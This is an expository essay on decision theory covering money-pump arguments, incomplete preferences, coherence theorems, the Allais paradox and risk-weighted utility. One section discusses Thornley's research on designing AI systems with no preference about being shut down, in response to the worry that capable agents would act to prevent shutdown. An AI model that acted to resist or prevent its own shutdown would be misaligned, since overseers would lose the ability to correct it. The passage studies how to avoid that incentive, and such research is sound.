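An agent may have to serve several people, or one person with several aims. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) considers an agent that can work or play each day. Play gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, work gives a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9, and the agent adds the two discounted totals.

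| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work forever | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. Tomorrow it makes the same calculation and puts work off again, so it ends up playing forever, which is the worst plan on the list.

Pitis proves that combining the totals differently won't solve the problem. He assumes that each party and the group satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and dynamic consistency, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every party is. John Harsanyi's theorem then implies that the group's value must be a weighted sum of the parties' values, with the same weights in every state. But each step into the future cuts the value of later play by half and that of later work by only a tenth, so a single group discount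 factor can't match both. There would be no conflict if the parties had equal discount factors.

We can fix this by letting the weights depend on history, multiplying each party's weight by its discount factor at every step. After one day, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Playing again before starting work is now worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, and starting work at once is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the agent keeps to its plan. To track these weights, the state needs only one extra number for each party.

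This makes the agent consistent by basing every later day's choices on the first day's preferences. After ten days, play has less than 0.3 per cent of the weight of work, even if the person who likes play cares about it as much as ever. Pitis suggests letting the weights drift back towards their original values, which would give up some consistency so that later preferences count.

### When the news arrives

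A student who has sat an exam can't change the result and may have no use for learning it early. In that case, an agent that maximises expected discounted reward is indifferent between hearing the result today and hearing it next month, but a student can reasonably prefer to know now or to wait.

The economists David Kreps and Evan Porteus gave a theory of preferences about when uncertainty resolves in 1978. The earlier proof of the Bellman relation relied on treating a coin toss before an action as equivalent to one after it. Kreps and Porteus instead apply independence only to lotteries that resolve at the same date. The value before a step can then be any increasing function W of the expected value after it, and W need not be linear.

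Let a pass be worth 10 and a fail 0, with even chances, and let W(x) = x²/10. The result takes effect in two months. If the student hears nothing until then, the exam will be worth W(5) = 2.5 to her in a month, so it is worth W(2.5) = 0.625 now. If she hears in a month, it will be worth either W(10) = 10 or W(0) = 0 then. These average 5, so the exam is worth W(5) = 2.5 now, and she prefers to hear early. If W curved the other way, she would prefer to hear late.

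Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin developed a widely used version in 1989. In a discounted sum, the curvature of the utility function determines both how much someone dislikes risk and how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. Epstein and Zin separate the two. If c is consumption today and V′ is value tomorrow, then

V = [(1 − γ)c^ρ + γ(E[V′^α])^(ρ/α)]^(1/ρ),

where α governs attitudes to risk and ρ governs attitudes to time. When α = ρ, this ranks prospects in the same way as ordinary discounted expected utility. When α is lower than ρ, the agent prefers early news.

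The principle of optimality still holds because W is increasing, but other useful properties may not. If a state always leads back to itself, the student's equation is V = V²/10, which has two solutions, 0 and 10. A modeller therefore has to check that the recursion has a unique solution. Learning from experience is also harder, because if the student averaged W over many passes and fails, she would get 5, when the correct value is W(5) = 2.5.

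### No single replacement

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of stating a goal. It counts one as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. It compares whole rankings because a learning agent may never find the best policy. The cliff walker's fitted model also goes wrong in that case.

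Subramani and colleagues find no method of specifying goals that is both more expressive than the rest and easy to optimise with current techniques. For example, *reward machines* let rewards depend on a small record of what has happened, and *linear temporal logic* scores a policy by its chance of making a formula true, such as "reach the door and never touch the water". Each can express a task that the other can't, and long-run average reward can express one that neither can. The most general methods allow any ranking of policies, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that no practical algorithm can optimise them in general.

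## Can agents that violate the axioms be exploited?

A delivery firm that limits its late parcels breaks two of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, yet its goal seems sensible. Defenders of the axioms reply that such agents can be exploited by a *money pump*, a series of trades that they willingly accept one by one but that leaves them worse off by their own preferences. If every violation made an agent exploitable in this way, the axioms would have a justification that didn't depend on how reasonable they sound.

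### Three contracts and a fee

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published the first money pump in 1955, as Gustafsson recounts in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). In his telling, a university has offered a woman a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). She prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C) to A because it pays much more. She prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) to C because it has more prestige and pays only slightly less, and she prefers A to B for the same reason. Her preferences are therefore cyclic, A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A. The dean charges her $20 each time to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now has her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades.

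To get from this story to the claim that cyclic preferences are irrational, we need several premises:

1. If she strictly prefers one contract to another, she will pay some small fee to get it.
2. At each offer, she goes by her preference between the options still open to her.
3. A contract is the same outcome for her however she came by it.
4. It is irrational to pay knowingly for something she could have kept for free.
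5. If her preferences would force her to do this in any possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.

Gustafsson defends the last premise by arguing that being rational shouldn't depend on luck. On this view, it doesn't matter that few deans behave this way.

The fee is the easiest part of the argument to defend. If the professor doesn't care about money, she isn't irrational to give it away, but the dean can instead take something she does care about, such as an hour of her time. If she cares only about whole dollars and won't give up a whole dollar for a trade, he can ask her to accept a small chance of losing one. He will then gain a dollar only occasionally, but he has no chance of losing anything.

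### Seeing the trades coming

The professor lost $60 because she considered each swap by itself. Suppose the dean charges only for the last swap, and let A− be contract A with $20 less. If the professor knows all three offers in advance, she can reason backward. She prefers A− to B, so she would accept the last offer, which means that accepting B would leave her with A−. She prefers C to A−, so she swaps A for C, declines B and pays nothing.

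The simple money pump therefore works only on an agent that looks just one step ahead or doesn't know what trades will be offered. Losing money to a better-informed trader is not a sign of irrationality.

However, the dean can rearrange his offers so that foresight works against her. She again starts with A, and the meeting ends as soon as she accepts an offer.

| Offer | If she accepts | What she expects if she refuses | Her choice |
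|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay $20 to end the meeting | A− | B | Accept |
| 2. Swap A for B | B | C | Accept |
| 3. Swap A for C | C | A | Accept |

She reasons backward from the last offer. She would take C there, so she would take B at the offer before it, so she pays $20 at the first offer. She could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers. In some other versions of the money pump, this reasoning requires her to trust that she would choose well even after making an irrational choice. Gustafsson avoids this assumption here because the dean gets his money at the first offer.

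She might resolve to refuse every offer and stick to that. Gustafsson replies that, at the third offer, she would then be turning down C even though she prefers it, all things considered. If her resolution changes her preferences so that she no longer wants C, she has given up her cyclic preferences, as the argument says she should. This reply is good if the question is whether her preferences are rational, but weaker if the question is what will happen to her. A program that carries out its plan keeps both the contract and the $20, even if its last refusal would count as irrational.

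### When is an outcome the same outcome?

The professor could also deny the third premise. Perhaps she prefers A− to B in general, but does not prefer "A− when I could have kept A for free" to B. She would then refuse the dean's first offer. But if any difference in how an outcome came about makes it a new outcome, no series of choices can violate transitivity.

Gustafsson treats two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Under this rule, Broome's Maurice, whose preferences among home, Rome and the mountains formed a cycle, is not irrational. Staying at home is cowardly only when the alternative is the mountains, and he may reasonably care about that. The professor, by contrast, can foresee that she won't keep A whatever she does now. Gustafsson considers it irrational for her to mind losing a chance she would later waste anyway.

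This is a judgement about what is worth caring about, and Gustafsson acknowledges that it departs from a purely formal theory of choice. Someone who thinks it can be reasonable to hate being made a fool of has no reason to accept the judgement.

### A pump for preferential gaps

The raffle player with incomplete preferences has two utility functions and prefers one option to another only when it has higher utility on both. Suppose losing £1 lowers both utilities by 0.02.

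| Option | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| A: a 60 per cent chance of the dinner | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A−: the same chance and £1 less | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| B: the cinema ticket | 0.70 | 0.40 |

She prefers A to A− (A minus £1), but she has a *preferential gap* between B and each of them. If she were indifferent between A and B, she would prefer B to A−.

She starts with A. At node 1 she can keep A and stop, or swap it for B and go on to node 2, where she can keep B or swap it for A−. She doesn't prefer A to B, so she may make the first swap, and she doesn't prefer B to A−, so she may make the second. If she makes both, she ends up with the raffle entry she started with and £1 less. An agent who was indifferent between A and B would never do this, because she would prefer B to A− and so keep B at node 2.

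The professor's preferences required her to pay, but the raffle player's only permit it, so she can stop at either node without acting against any preference. Gustafsson points out that the trader can't rely on this scheme either, since he may end up having only exchanged a ticket for a raffle entry.

### Thornley's policy

The philosopher Elliott Thornley thinks that agents with gaps in their preferences can protect themselves by never choosing an option they like less than one they have already turned down. He states this policy in a reply to Wentworth and Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). Once the raffle player has swapped A for B, she has turned down A, so she refuses A− and keeps B.

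The policy would be a poor defence if it sometimes made her act against her preferences. Thornley argues that it never does, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and that she knows what choices she will face and plans for them. Suppose that at node 2 the policy forbids X, because she turned down Z earlier and prefers Z to X, so she must take the only other option, Y. This goes against her preferences only if she prefers X to Y. But then, by transitivity, she also prefers Z to Y. Both options at node 2 are therefore worse than Z, and she would have foreseen this and taken Z earlier.

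Against policies of this kind, Gustafsson holds that the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach. At node 2 she can no longer have A, so having given it up should not affect her choice, and she may rationally choose either B or A−. If she ends up with A−, her mistake must have been leaving node 1, since leaving risked something worse than A and offered nothing she preferred to A. A rational agent with a gap should therefore keep A as a precaution.

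He then builds a pump that exploits this precaution. Let A−− be the raffle entry with £2 less (0.56 on both functions) and B− be the ticket with £1 less (0.68 and 0.38). She starts with A, and accepting any offer ends the series.

| Offer | If she accepts | What may follow if she refuses | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A− | A−− or B | Accept |
| 2 | A−− | B | Either |
| 3 | B | A or B− | Accept |
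| 4 | B− | A | Either |

At offer 4 she has a gap between A and B−, so she might choose either. Refusing offer 3 could therefore leave her with B−, which is worse than B, and can't get her anything she prefers to B. As a precaution, she would accept B. At offer 2 she might accept or refuse. Refusing offer 1 could thus leave her with A−−, which is worse than A−, and given her later choices it can't get her anything she prefers to A−. So this time her preferences and the precaution together require her to pay £1 at offer 1, though she could have kept A by refusing all four offers.

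Thornley's policy blocks this pump too. If the agent refuses offer 1, she won't accept A−− at offer 2, because she has turned down A−. If she refuses offer 3, she won't accept B− at offer 4, because she has turned down B. She can therefore refuse offer 1 without risking a worse outcome.

The dispute is over whether an option an agent can no longer have may settle a choice that her present preferences leave open. Gustafsson says it may not, and he thinks that even an agent who is certain she would never take B− should take the precaution, because whether a choice is rational now can't depend on what she will in fact do later. This seems the weakest step in the argument, because an agent who knows she will follow the policy has nothing to guard against. Following the policy also protects her even if rationality doesn't require it.

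### Do the gaps last?

Thornley's interest in gaps comes from AI safety. He hopes to design AI systems that have no preference about when people shut them down, and so don't spend effort on preventing or causing it. The design is no use if capable systems tend to fill in their gaps, as Wentworth and Lorell, who are themselves researchers in AI safety, argue they will. They imagine sharing a pizza, with these utilities:

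| Topping | John Wentworth | David Lorell |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David receive random offers to change their pizza, and either can veto a change. John vetoes changing from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes changing from anchovy to pepperoni. They can therefore get stuck with mushroom even though both prefer pepperoni. Before any offers arrive, they could agree to drop these two vetoes, which would give the pair a complete ranking of the three toppings.

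The agreement might be bad for David if it led to much less anchovy, so he and John make it partly random. Suppose that dropping John's veto would change 10 of every hundred pizzas from mushroom to anchovy, and dropping David's would change 20 from anchovy to pepperoni. If they drop John's veto for certain and David's with probability one half, they can expect as much anchovy as before, 10 fewer mushroom pizzas and 10 more pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a single agent with incomplete preferences has the same incentive to commit to a complete ranking.

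Thornley objects that the veto is short-sighted. Under his alternative, which he calls Caprice, an agent never makes a series of trades if another available series is at least as good on every utility function and better on at least one. Otherwise, it chooses arbitrarily. If the pair follow this rule and know that an offer of pepperoni will come later, they accept anchovy first, so they don't need a contract.

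Wentworth answers that even an agent that plans ahead often doesn't know which offers will come. Thornley replies that the agent can treat each option as a lottery over what may follow. If it doesn't know that a better trade was possible, missing the trade gives it no reason to change its preferences. He concedes that a far-sighted designer might gain by completing the preferences of a short-sighted agent, but only if some offers are more likely than others. Suppose instead that two offers are equally likely. Half the time, taking B would have led to an improved A, and half the time, taking A would have led to an improved B. If the agent keeps A with probability p and B otherwise, it misses an improvement on what it holds with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5, whatever p is, so committing to A or to B doesn't help.

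Petersen (2023) formalises the defence in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Under his rule, *Dynamic Strong Maximality*, the agent considers the plans its preferences allow and avoids any that was worse than another of those plans at an earlier point. He proves that an agent using this rule to plan backward never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when chance events intervene.

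He also argues that the rule doesn't fill in the gaps in an agent's preferences if the agent knows the whole tree, because it could have chosen any of several plans at the start. Once a mule that can't compare hay with water has set off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but its choice was still arbitrary.

Unexpected choices are harder to deal with. Suppose the raffle player takes B over A, thinking this is her last choice, and then gets the chance to swap B for A−. The rule makes her refuse, although she has no preference between the two. Petersen proves that this effect has a limit. If the options fall into groups, and the agent can compare any two options within a group but none across groups, its choice will always remain arbitrary among a set that includes at least one option from each group.

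Wentworth is not satisfied with the argument about known trees, because an agent that picks a plan at the start and sticks to it behaves from then on as if its preferences were complete. He thinks this behavior is what matters for a shutdown button. Petersen replies that the agent might choose differently if it faced the same options again. The two are looking at different evidence. A single run of choices may fit a complete ranking even when the agent's preferences have gaps, because the gaps show up only in what it would do over many runs or after a small change to one of the options. Petersen's theorems show that an agent can avoid sure losses without complete preferences, but they don't show that a system with gaps would leave its shutdown button alone, which in Thornley's proposal depends on further conditions.

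### The other three axioms

Gustafsson takes the axioms in a fixed order because his later arguments rely on his earlier ones.

| Axiom | What the trader exploits | Axioms the argument relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The precaution that an agent with gaps takes | None |
| Transitivity | A cycle made by adding small fees | Completeness |
| Independence | Trades before and after a chance event | Completeness, transitivity |
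| Continuity | A fixed fee for a minute change in probability | The other three |

The fees can turn intransitive indifference into a strict cycle. Suppose someone can't taste the difference between one and two lumps of sugar in her coffee, or between two and three. She is indifferent in both cases, but she prefers three lumps to one, and would pay two cents for three lumps rather than have one for free. She prefers two lumps for one cent to three for two cents, because she likes the cups equally and saves a cent. For the same reason, she prefers one lump for free to two for one cent. These preferences form a strict cycle, so the dean's pump works on her. If she had preferential gaps instead of indifference, saving a cent might not make her prefer the cheaper cup, so this argument needs completeness.

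Thornley suspects that if completeness fails, none of the money pumps for the other axioms works. He is right about Gustafsson's arguments for the full axioms, but Gustafsson also defends weaker conditions without assuming completeness. One is *strong acyclicity*, which forbids a circle of "at least as good as" rankings that contains a strict preference. Petersen assumes this condition. Another is a weak form of independence, by which someone who strictly prefers L to M never strictly prefers a mixture containing M to the same mixture with L in place of M. An agent with incomplete preferences therefore still has to avoid some kinds of inconsistency.

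The argument for the full independence axiom also needs a dominance principle, which says that making one possible prize worse makes the whole lottery worse. Whether dominance principles apply to agents with gaps in their preferences is still an open question. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) examines one such principle.

There is no true money pump against agents that violate continuity. Someone who will accept no risk of death will pay a penny to remove a risk of 10 per cent or of one in a billion. A trader can collect this fixed fee in return for almost nothing, but the buyer doesn't suffer a sure loss, because the trader removes a real risk. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, calls this *quasi-exploitation* and doubts that capable agents would avoid it. An AI system that regarded the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely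 bad might pay to reduce any chance of it. But a swindler who offered to prevent such suffering for £100 would still have to convince the system that this was the best use of the money.

### Are there coherence theorems?

Writers on AI safety often appeal to "coherence theorems". These are supposed to prove that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to follow a *dominated* strategy, one that is worse than some available alternative in at least one respect and better in none. Thornley examined the theorems they cite and concluded that none proves this.

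| Theorem | What it establishes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms have an expected-utility representation | Any link between the axioms and losses |
| Dutch book theorems | Someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept bets that are sure to lose | Conditions on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions work like probabilities | Preferences and losses |
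| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probabilities, none of them zero | Any argument for completeness and transitivity, which it assumes |

The complete class theorem comes closest. Suppose the driver doesn't know how likely a queue on the motorway is. As before, the motorway is worth 10 if it is clear and 0 if there is a queue, and the back road is worth 9. A third route, through the town, is worth 9.2 if the motorway is clear and 6 if it isn't. No probability of a queue makes the town route best. It is also dominated, because a driver who takes the motorway with probability 0.3 and the back road otherwise expects 9.3 if the motorway is clear and 6.3 if it isn't. According to the theorem, an option is dominated exactly when no probability makes it best. But applying the theorem requires a utility for each outcome, so it can't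 show that a driver who can't rank the outcomes is making a mistake.

The stronger claim appears to have begun with Steve Omohundro's *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), in which he tried to derive expected utility from an agent's lack of vulnerabilities, without assuming the axioms. Thornley finds that the derivation overlooks completeness, so it treats preferences without cycles as if they ranked everything in a single order. It also overlooks continuity.

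Critics reply that Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem is too narrow. Every theorem has conditions, and people who describe one in plain English usually leave some of them out. A theorem that starts from the absence of money pumps is also easy to prove. Let p(x, y) be the amount an agent would pay to switch from x to y, negative if it would need compensation. If p(x, y) and p(y, z) are positive and p(z, x) is not negative, a trader can profit by moving the agent from x to y to z and back to x. So an agent that would pay for the first two switches and cannot be pumped must demand compensation for switching from z back to x.

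Thornley accepts this theorem but points out that it rules out only cycles, which is much less than establishing expected utility. Assigning a number to every switch also assumes completeness. By the end of the exchange, the two sides agree about the mathematics. If preferences are complete and transitive, the complete class theorem links expected utility to avoiding dominated strategies. No theorem that anyone has cited does so without completeness. The critics think writers should mention completeness as a condition, while Thornley thinks omitting it makes the usual claim false.

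### Rational agents and capable agents

Gustafsson's conclusion is about what rationality requires. He says he isn't trying to show that acyclic preferences are useful or that cyclic ones are likely to do harm, but someone who predicts that capable agents will satisfy the axioms needs to show something like this.

Bales examines the prediction for AI systems at least as capable as people. The argument for it is that breaking any of the axioms makes a system exploitable, and that developers and competition will remove exploitable behaviour because it makes systems less competent. He rejects the first step because he thinks a system can violate continuity without being exploitable. But he suspects, contrary to Thornley, that the money pump for completeness works when the aim is to predict behaviour. Most of his doubts are about the second step.

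An agent that violates the axioms loses nothing until someone exploits the violation. To exploit cyclic preferences, a trader would have to know about them, want to profit from them and have the right goods to offer. Satisfying the axioms is also poor protection, since expected-utility maximisers can still be exploited through fraud, threats and superior information.

Removing every inconsistency takes effort that might have made the system better at finance, and computing exact expected utilities is intractable when the description of the world is detailed enough. A system with cyclic preferences might also have reason to keep the cycle in a successor. If it prefers C to A, and the successor prefers A to C, the successor will pay for exchanges that the original system considers harmful.

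Bales adds that company boards face strong competition and still decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. If Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X, then majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Boards presumably keep using majority vote because money pumps are rare or because voting has other advantages.

He ends with a weaker prediction, that the threat of exploitation will push capable systems towards behaving like expected-utility maximisers, mainly in situations they meet often and where somebody is likely to exploit them. A trading program that sees the same few assets thousands of times a day would then face pressure to rank them consistently, but much less pressure to have consistent preferences among options nobody will offer it.

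## Does rationality require independence?

The money pump against agents that violate independence requires trades both before and after a chance event, so the strength of this argument depends on how an agent should treat a risk that is already over. Philosophers and economists have mostly debated this using a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953.

### The Allais choices

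Someone will draw one of 100 numbered tickets. A player chooses between A and B, and then, in a separate game, between C and D.

| Option | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

Many people prefer B to A, because B makes them millionaires for certain. They also prefer C to D, because a 10 per cent chance of $5 million looks better than an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. No utility function fits both preferences. If u(1) is the utility of $1 million, and so on, preferring B to A means

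u(1) > 0.89u(1) + 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0), so 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

Preferring C to D means

0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0), so 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1).

These results contradict each other whatever the utilities are, so it doesn't help to suppose that the fifth million matters less than the first.

These choices conflict with independence. Tickets 1–89 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D. On the other eleven tickets, A matches C and B matches D. Under independence, tickets 1–89 can't affect either preference, so anyone who picks B over A should pick D over C.

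### A mistake, or a bad description?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Savage, Samuelson and Harsanyi all found independence or its close relatives intuitively correct. If they are right, the common choices are a mistake. The table supports their view, because it is hard to say why tickets that pay the same whichever gamble the player picks should matter. But a player can study the table and still want a sure million when one is offered.

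Other defenders of expected utility say that the table leaves out regret. If the player chooses A and ticket 100 comes up, she gets nothing and knows that she turned down a certain million. She has less to regret after choosing C, since she never had more than an 11 per cent chance of winning. Suppose that nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 10 and 12, and that "nothing, after turning down a certain million" has a utility of −20. Then B has an expected utility of 10 and A has 8.9 + 1.2 − 0.2 = 9.9, while C has 1.2 and D has 1.1, so the common choices, B and C, maximise expected utility.

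Regret doesn't explain every case. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a player near the end of her life whose children will receive the money without ever learning about the draw. Nobody will feel regret, but she might still choose B and C. We could then include the risk itself in the description of the outcome, as "nothing, after taking an avoidable risk".

This rescues the theory at the expense of the argument for it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires the agent to rank every lottery over the outcomes, and some of those lotteries are now impossible. For the mother with one treat, "Abbie gets it without a lottery" can't be a prize in a lottery. Von Neumann's method of measuring utility therefore stops working for anyone who cares about such things. (Critics also complain that redescription can make any behaviour fit.)

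Redescription can't help with a player who cares only about money. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) calls such a player Frieda and asks what, if anything, she is doing wrong when she picks B and C.

### The same choice in a tree

The most influential case against Frieda uses a decision tree. The organisers first announce whether the winning ticket is in 1–89 or 90–100. If it is in 1–89, she wins nothing. If it is in 90–100, she can take $1 million or gamble on a ten-in-eleven chance of $5 million. Planning to gamble gives her option C, and planning to take the million gives her D. The tree for A and B is the same except that tickets 1–89 pay $1 million.

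Once Frieda hears "90–100", she faces the same choice in both trees. She follows B and D if she takes the million both times, and A and C if she gambles both times. To follow B and C, she would have to take the million in one tree and gamble in the other.

*Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (Hammond, 1988) derives the independence axiom from this kind of reasoning, using two assumptions. The first is dynamic consistency, which here means that the agent carries out the plan she preferred at the start. The second is that only what lies ahead matters, so she treats the rest of a decision tree as if it were a new problem.

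Suppose an agent receives N with probability 1 − p and otherwise gets to choose between L and M. Before the draw, she chooses between the plans pL + (1 − p)N and pM + (1 − p)N. If only what lies ahead matters to her, then after the draw she chooses between L and M as she would if there had been no draw. Dynamic consistency requires this choice to match her original plan. She therefore prefers pL + (1 − p)N to pM + (1 − p)N exactly when she prefers L to M, which is the independence axiom.

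(The labels vary between writers. Hammond, in *Rationality in Economics*, uses "dynamic consistency" for the assumption about what lies ahead. He uses "consequentialism" for the requirement that the shape of a tree make no difference to which consequences an agent ends up with.)

Hammond has to leave out branches with zero probability, because if p were 0, both plans would give N for certain and the agent would have to be indifferent between any L and any M. He also needs a continuity condition to get from independence to expected utility. His assumptions yield a complete ranking only in a weak sense. As Grilo (2026) explains in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, a summary of Hammond's paper, a rule that allows either of two options counts as ranking them equal, so the ranking can't distinguish indifference from a preferential gap.

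### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

Suppose Frieda prefers C to D before the draw but would rather have the certain million once she hears "90–100". She can pay $100 in advance to bind herself to the gamble. What she does depends on what kind of chooser she is.

| Chooser | Before the draw | After hearing "90–100" |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Plans to gamble and sees no need to pay | Takes the million |
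| Sophisticated | Foresees that she would take the million, so pays $100 | Has to gamble |
| Resolute | Plans to gamble and doesn't pay | Gambles, as planned |

The naive chooser ends up with D, which she ranked below C. She can also lose money for certain. Suppose the organisers will give her the million by default if the ticket is in 90–100. She pays $100 to replace the million with the gamble, and if she then hears "90–100", she pays another $100 to change it back. Whichever ticket is drawn, she ends up at least $100 poorer than if she had kept the default.

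The sophisticated chooser reasons backward and treats the free route to the gamble as unavailable. Hammond compares her to Odysseus, who wanted to hear the Sirens, foresaw that he would steer towards them, and made sure beforehand that he couldn't. But on every ticket Frieda has $100 less than if she had refused to pay and then gambled. So by her own standards, she has chosen a worse course than one that was available to her.

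### Machina and the risks already run

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejects the assumption that only what lies ahead matters. He says that for an agent whose preferences violate independence, a risk that didn't come true is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", but can still matter to her choice. On his account, Frieda gambles in one tree because she has just run an 89 per cent risk of winning nothing. In the other tree she ran no such risk, so she takes the million. She carries out both plans willingly and doesn't need a binding contract.

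His example of the mother shows how reasonable this can be. Suppose she tosses the coin and Abbie wins the treat. If only what lay ahead mattered, she should toss again, because she prefers a toss to giving Abbie the treat outright. The same would be true if Ben had won, so she would never hand over the treat. A sensible mother stops after one toss because she remembers that both children have had their chance.

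The reply is less convincing for other goals. *Why you must maximize expected utility* considers someone who wants to save as many lives as possible and must choose between rescue plans at 12:01. Which plan is better doesn't seem to depend on whether she had a chance to decide differently at 11:59. The mother has a reason to consider what happened earlier, because fairness concerns how the treat was allocated. Frieda cares only about money, and it is harder to see what the earlier risk has to do with how much she will have.

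Machina's agent also has to decide which past risks count. Frieda has taken risks all her life, and the decision tree she now faces is only the latest part of a larger tree. In a Bellman model, her state would have to record every past risk that still affected her choices.

### McClennen and keeping to a plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice instead. A resolute Frieda may be tempted by the certain million when she hears "90–100", but she gambles because that was her plan. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld objects that this option isn't available to her. If she will prefer the million when the time comes, she will take it, so she can't blame herself for not gambling.

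*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* replies that the course is unavailable only because Frieda insists on following her latest preference. Whether rationality requires her to do that depends on her ends.

Suppose first that she values some gambles for their own sake, as well as for the money they may bring. Then taking the million serves her ends at the time she takes it. It isn't what she wanted earlier, but her ends have changed. We also can no longer criticise much stranger choices. Someone with a strong enough desire for certainty could prefer a sure prize to a gamble that paid more on every ticket.

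If Frieda instead cares only about money, paying $100 for nothing is a real failure, because it leaves her poorer on every ticket. But she no longer has to satisfy her preference for the certain million over the gamble for its own sake. If the Cookie Monster cares only about cookies, it seems permissible for him either to keep 40 cookies or to give them up for an even chance of 100. Likewise, Frieda can reasonably take the gamble despite her passing preference, and so avoid the fee.

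On either account of her ends, she can be rational without satisfying independence. An agent whose preferences satisfy the axiom avoids the fee automatically, which is a good reason to have such preferences. But an agent whose preferences violate it can also avoid the fee by keeping to a plan.

The tree argument has a second gap: it requires the same outcome to appear at several places in a tree. Schwarz, in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, points out that this may be impossible if outcomes include everything an agent cares about. He suggests testing rules on an agent who cares only about money, then adopting the simplest general rule that passes. This would solve the problem with outcomes, but a resolute Frieda would still pass the test.

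### Buchak's alternative

If rationality doesn't require independence, we need another account of how a rational agent may value a gamble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to an even chance of two cups or none. One can't tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but doesn't like giving up a guaranteed minimum. Expected utility theory can't distinguish between them because it explains all caution by the shape of the utility function.

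Attributing all of an agent's caution to her utility function also has strange consequences for large bets. Matthew Rabin proved that an expected-utility maximiser who would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large.

The philosopher Lara Buchak adds a *risk function* r, which says how much weight an agent gives to improvements that come only with some probability. We order the outcomes from worst, x₁, to best, xₙ. The risk-weighted expected utility of a gamble is then

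u(x₁) + Σ r(chance of getting at least xᵢ) × [u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)],

where the sum runs from the second-worst outcome to the best. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent is cautious. For the second coffee drinker, an even chance of two cups or none is worth 0.5² × 2 = 0.5 cups, so she prefers one for certain.

Suppose $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 10 and 20. Option A guarantees a utility of at least 0, with a 99 per cent chance of at least 10 and a 10 per cent chance of another 10. With r(p) = p², it is worth 0.99² × 10 + 0.10² × 10 = 9.901.

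| Option | Expected utility | Risk-weighted, with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10.9 | 9.901 |
| B | 10 | 10 |
| C | 2 | 0.2 |
| D | 1.1 | 0.121 |

The risk-weighted agent makes the common choices, B and C, without any redescription, and she never prefers an option that pays less on every ticket.

But she may still depart from her plans in decision trees. In the tree for A and B, she plans to take the million. Once she hears "90–100", she gambles, because the gamble is worth (10/11)² × 20, or about 16.5, and the million is worth only 10. If she is sophisticated, she will pay a small fee beforehand to bind herself to the million, though she could have had it for free.

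With the same numbers, she may refuse free information. If she chooses before the announcement, she gets B, which is worth 10 to her. If she waits to hear it, she gets A, which is worth 9.901. She would therefore rather not hear it, whereas an expected-utility maximiser in this tree can only gain by hearing the announcement before choosing.

This objection usually starts from I. J. Good's 1967 work on the value of evidence. It seems to be the strongest objection, since avoiding relevant facts is a strange way to pursue any goal. It doesn't apply to a resolute version of the agent, because she can listen to the announcement and take the million anyway. Buchak's theory is therefore much more attractive with resolute choice than without it.

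### The long run

A defender of expected utility can still ask why an agent should weight outcomes by anything other than their probabilities. One traditional argument is that maximising expected utility does best in the long run. Suppose a bet costs 40p and pays £1 if a fair coin lands heads, so it gains 10p on average. Someone who buys it 1,000 times has about a 99.9 per cent chance of seeing between 450 and 550 heads, and so making a profit of £50 to £150.

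By the law of large numbers, the average gain over many independent repetitions of a gamble is very likely to be close to the expected gain. The gambles don't have to be identical, provided they are independent and none is too extreme.

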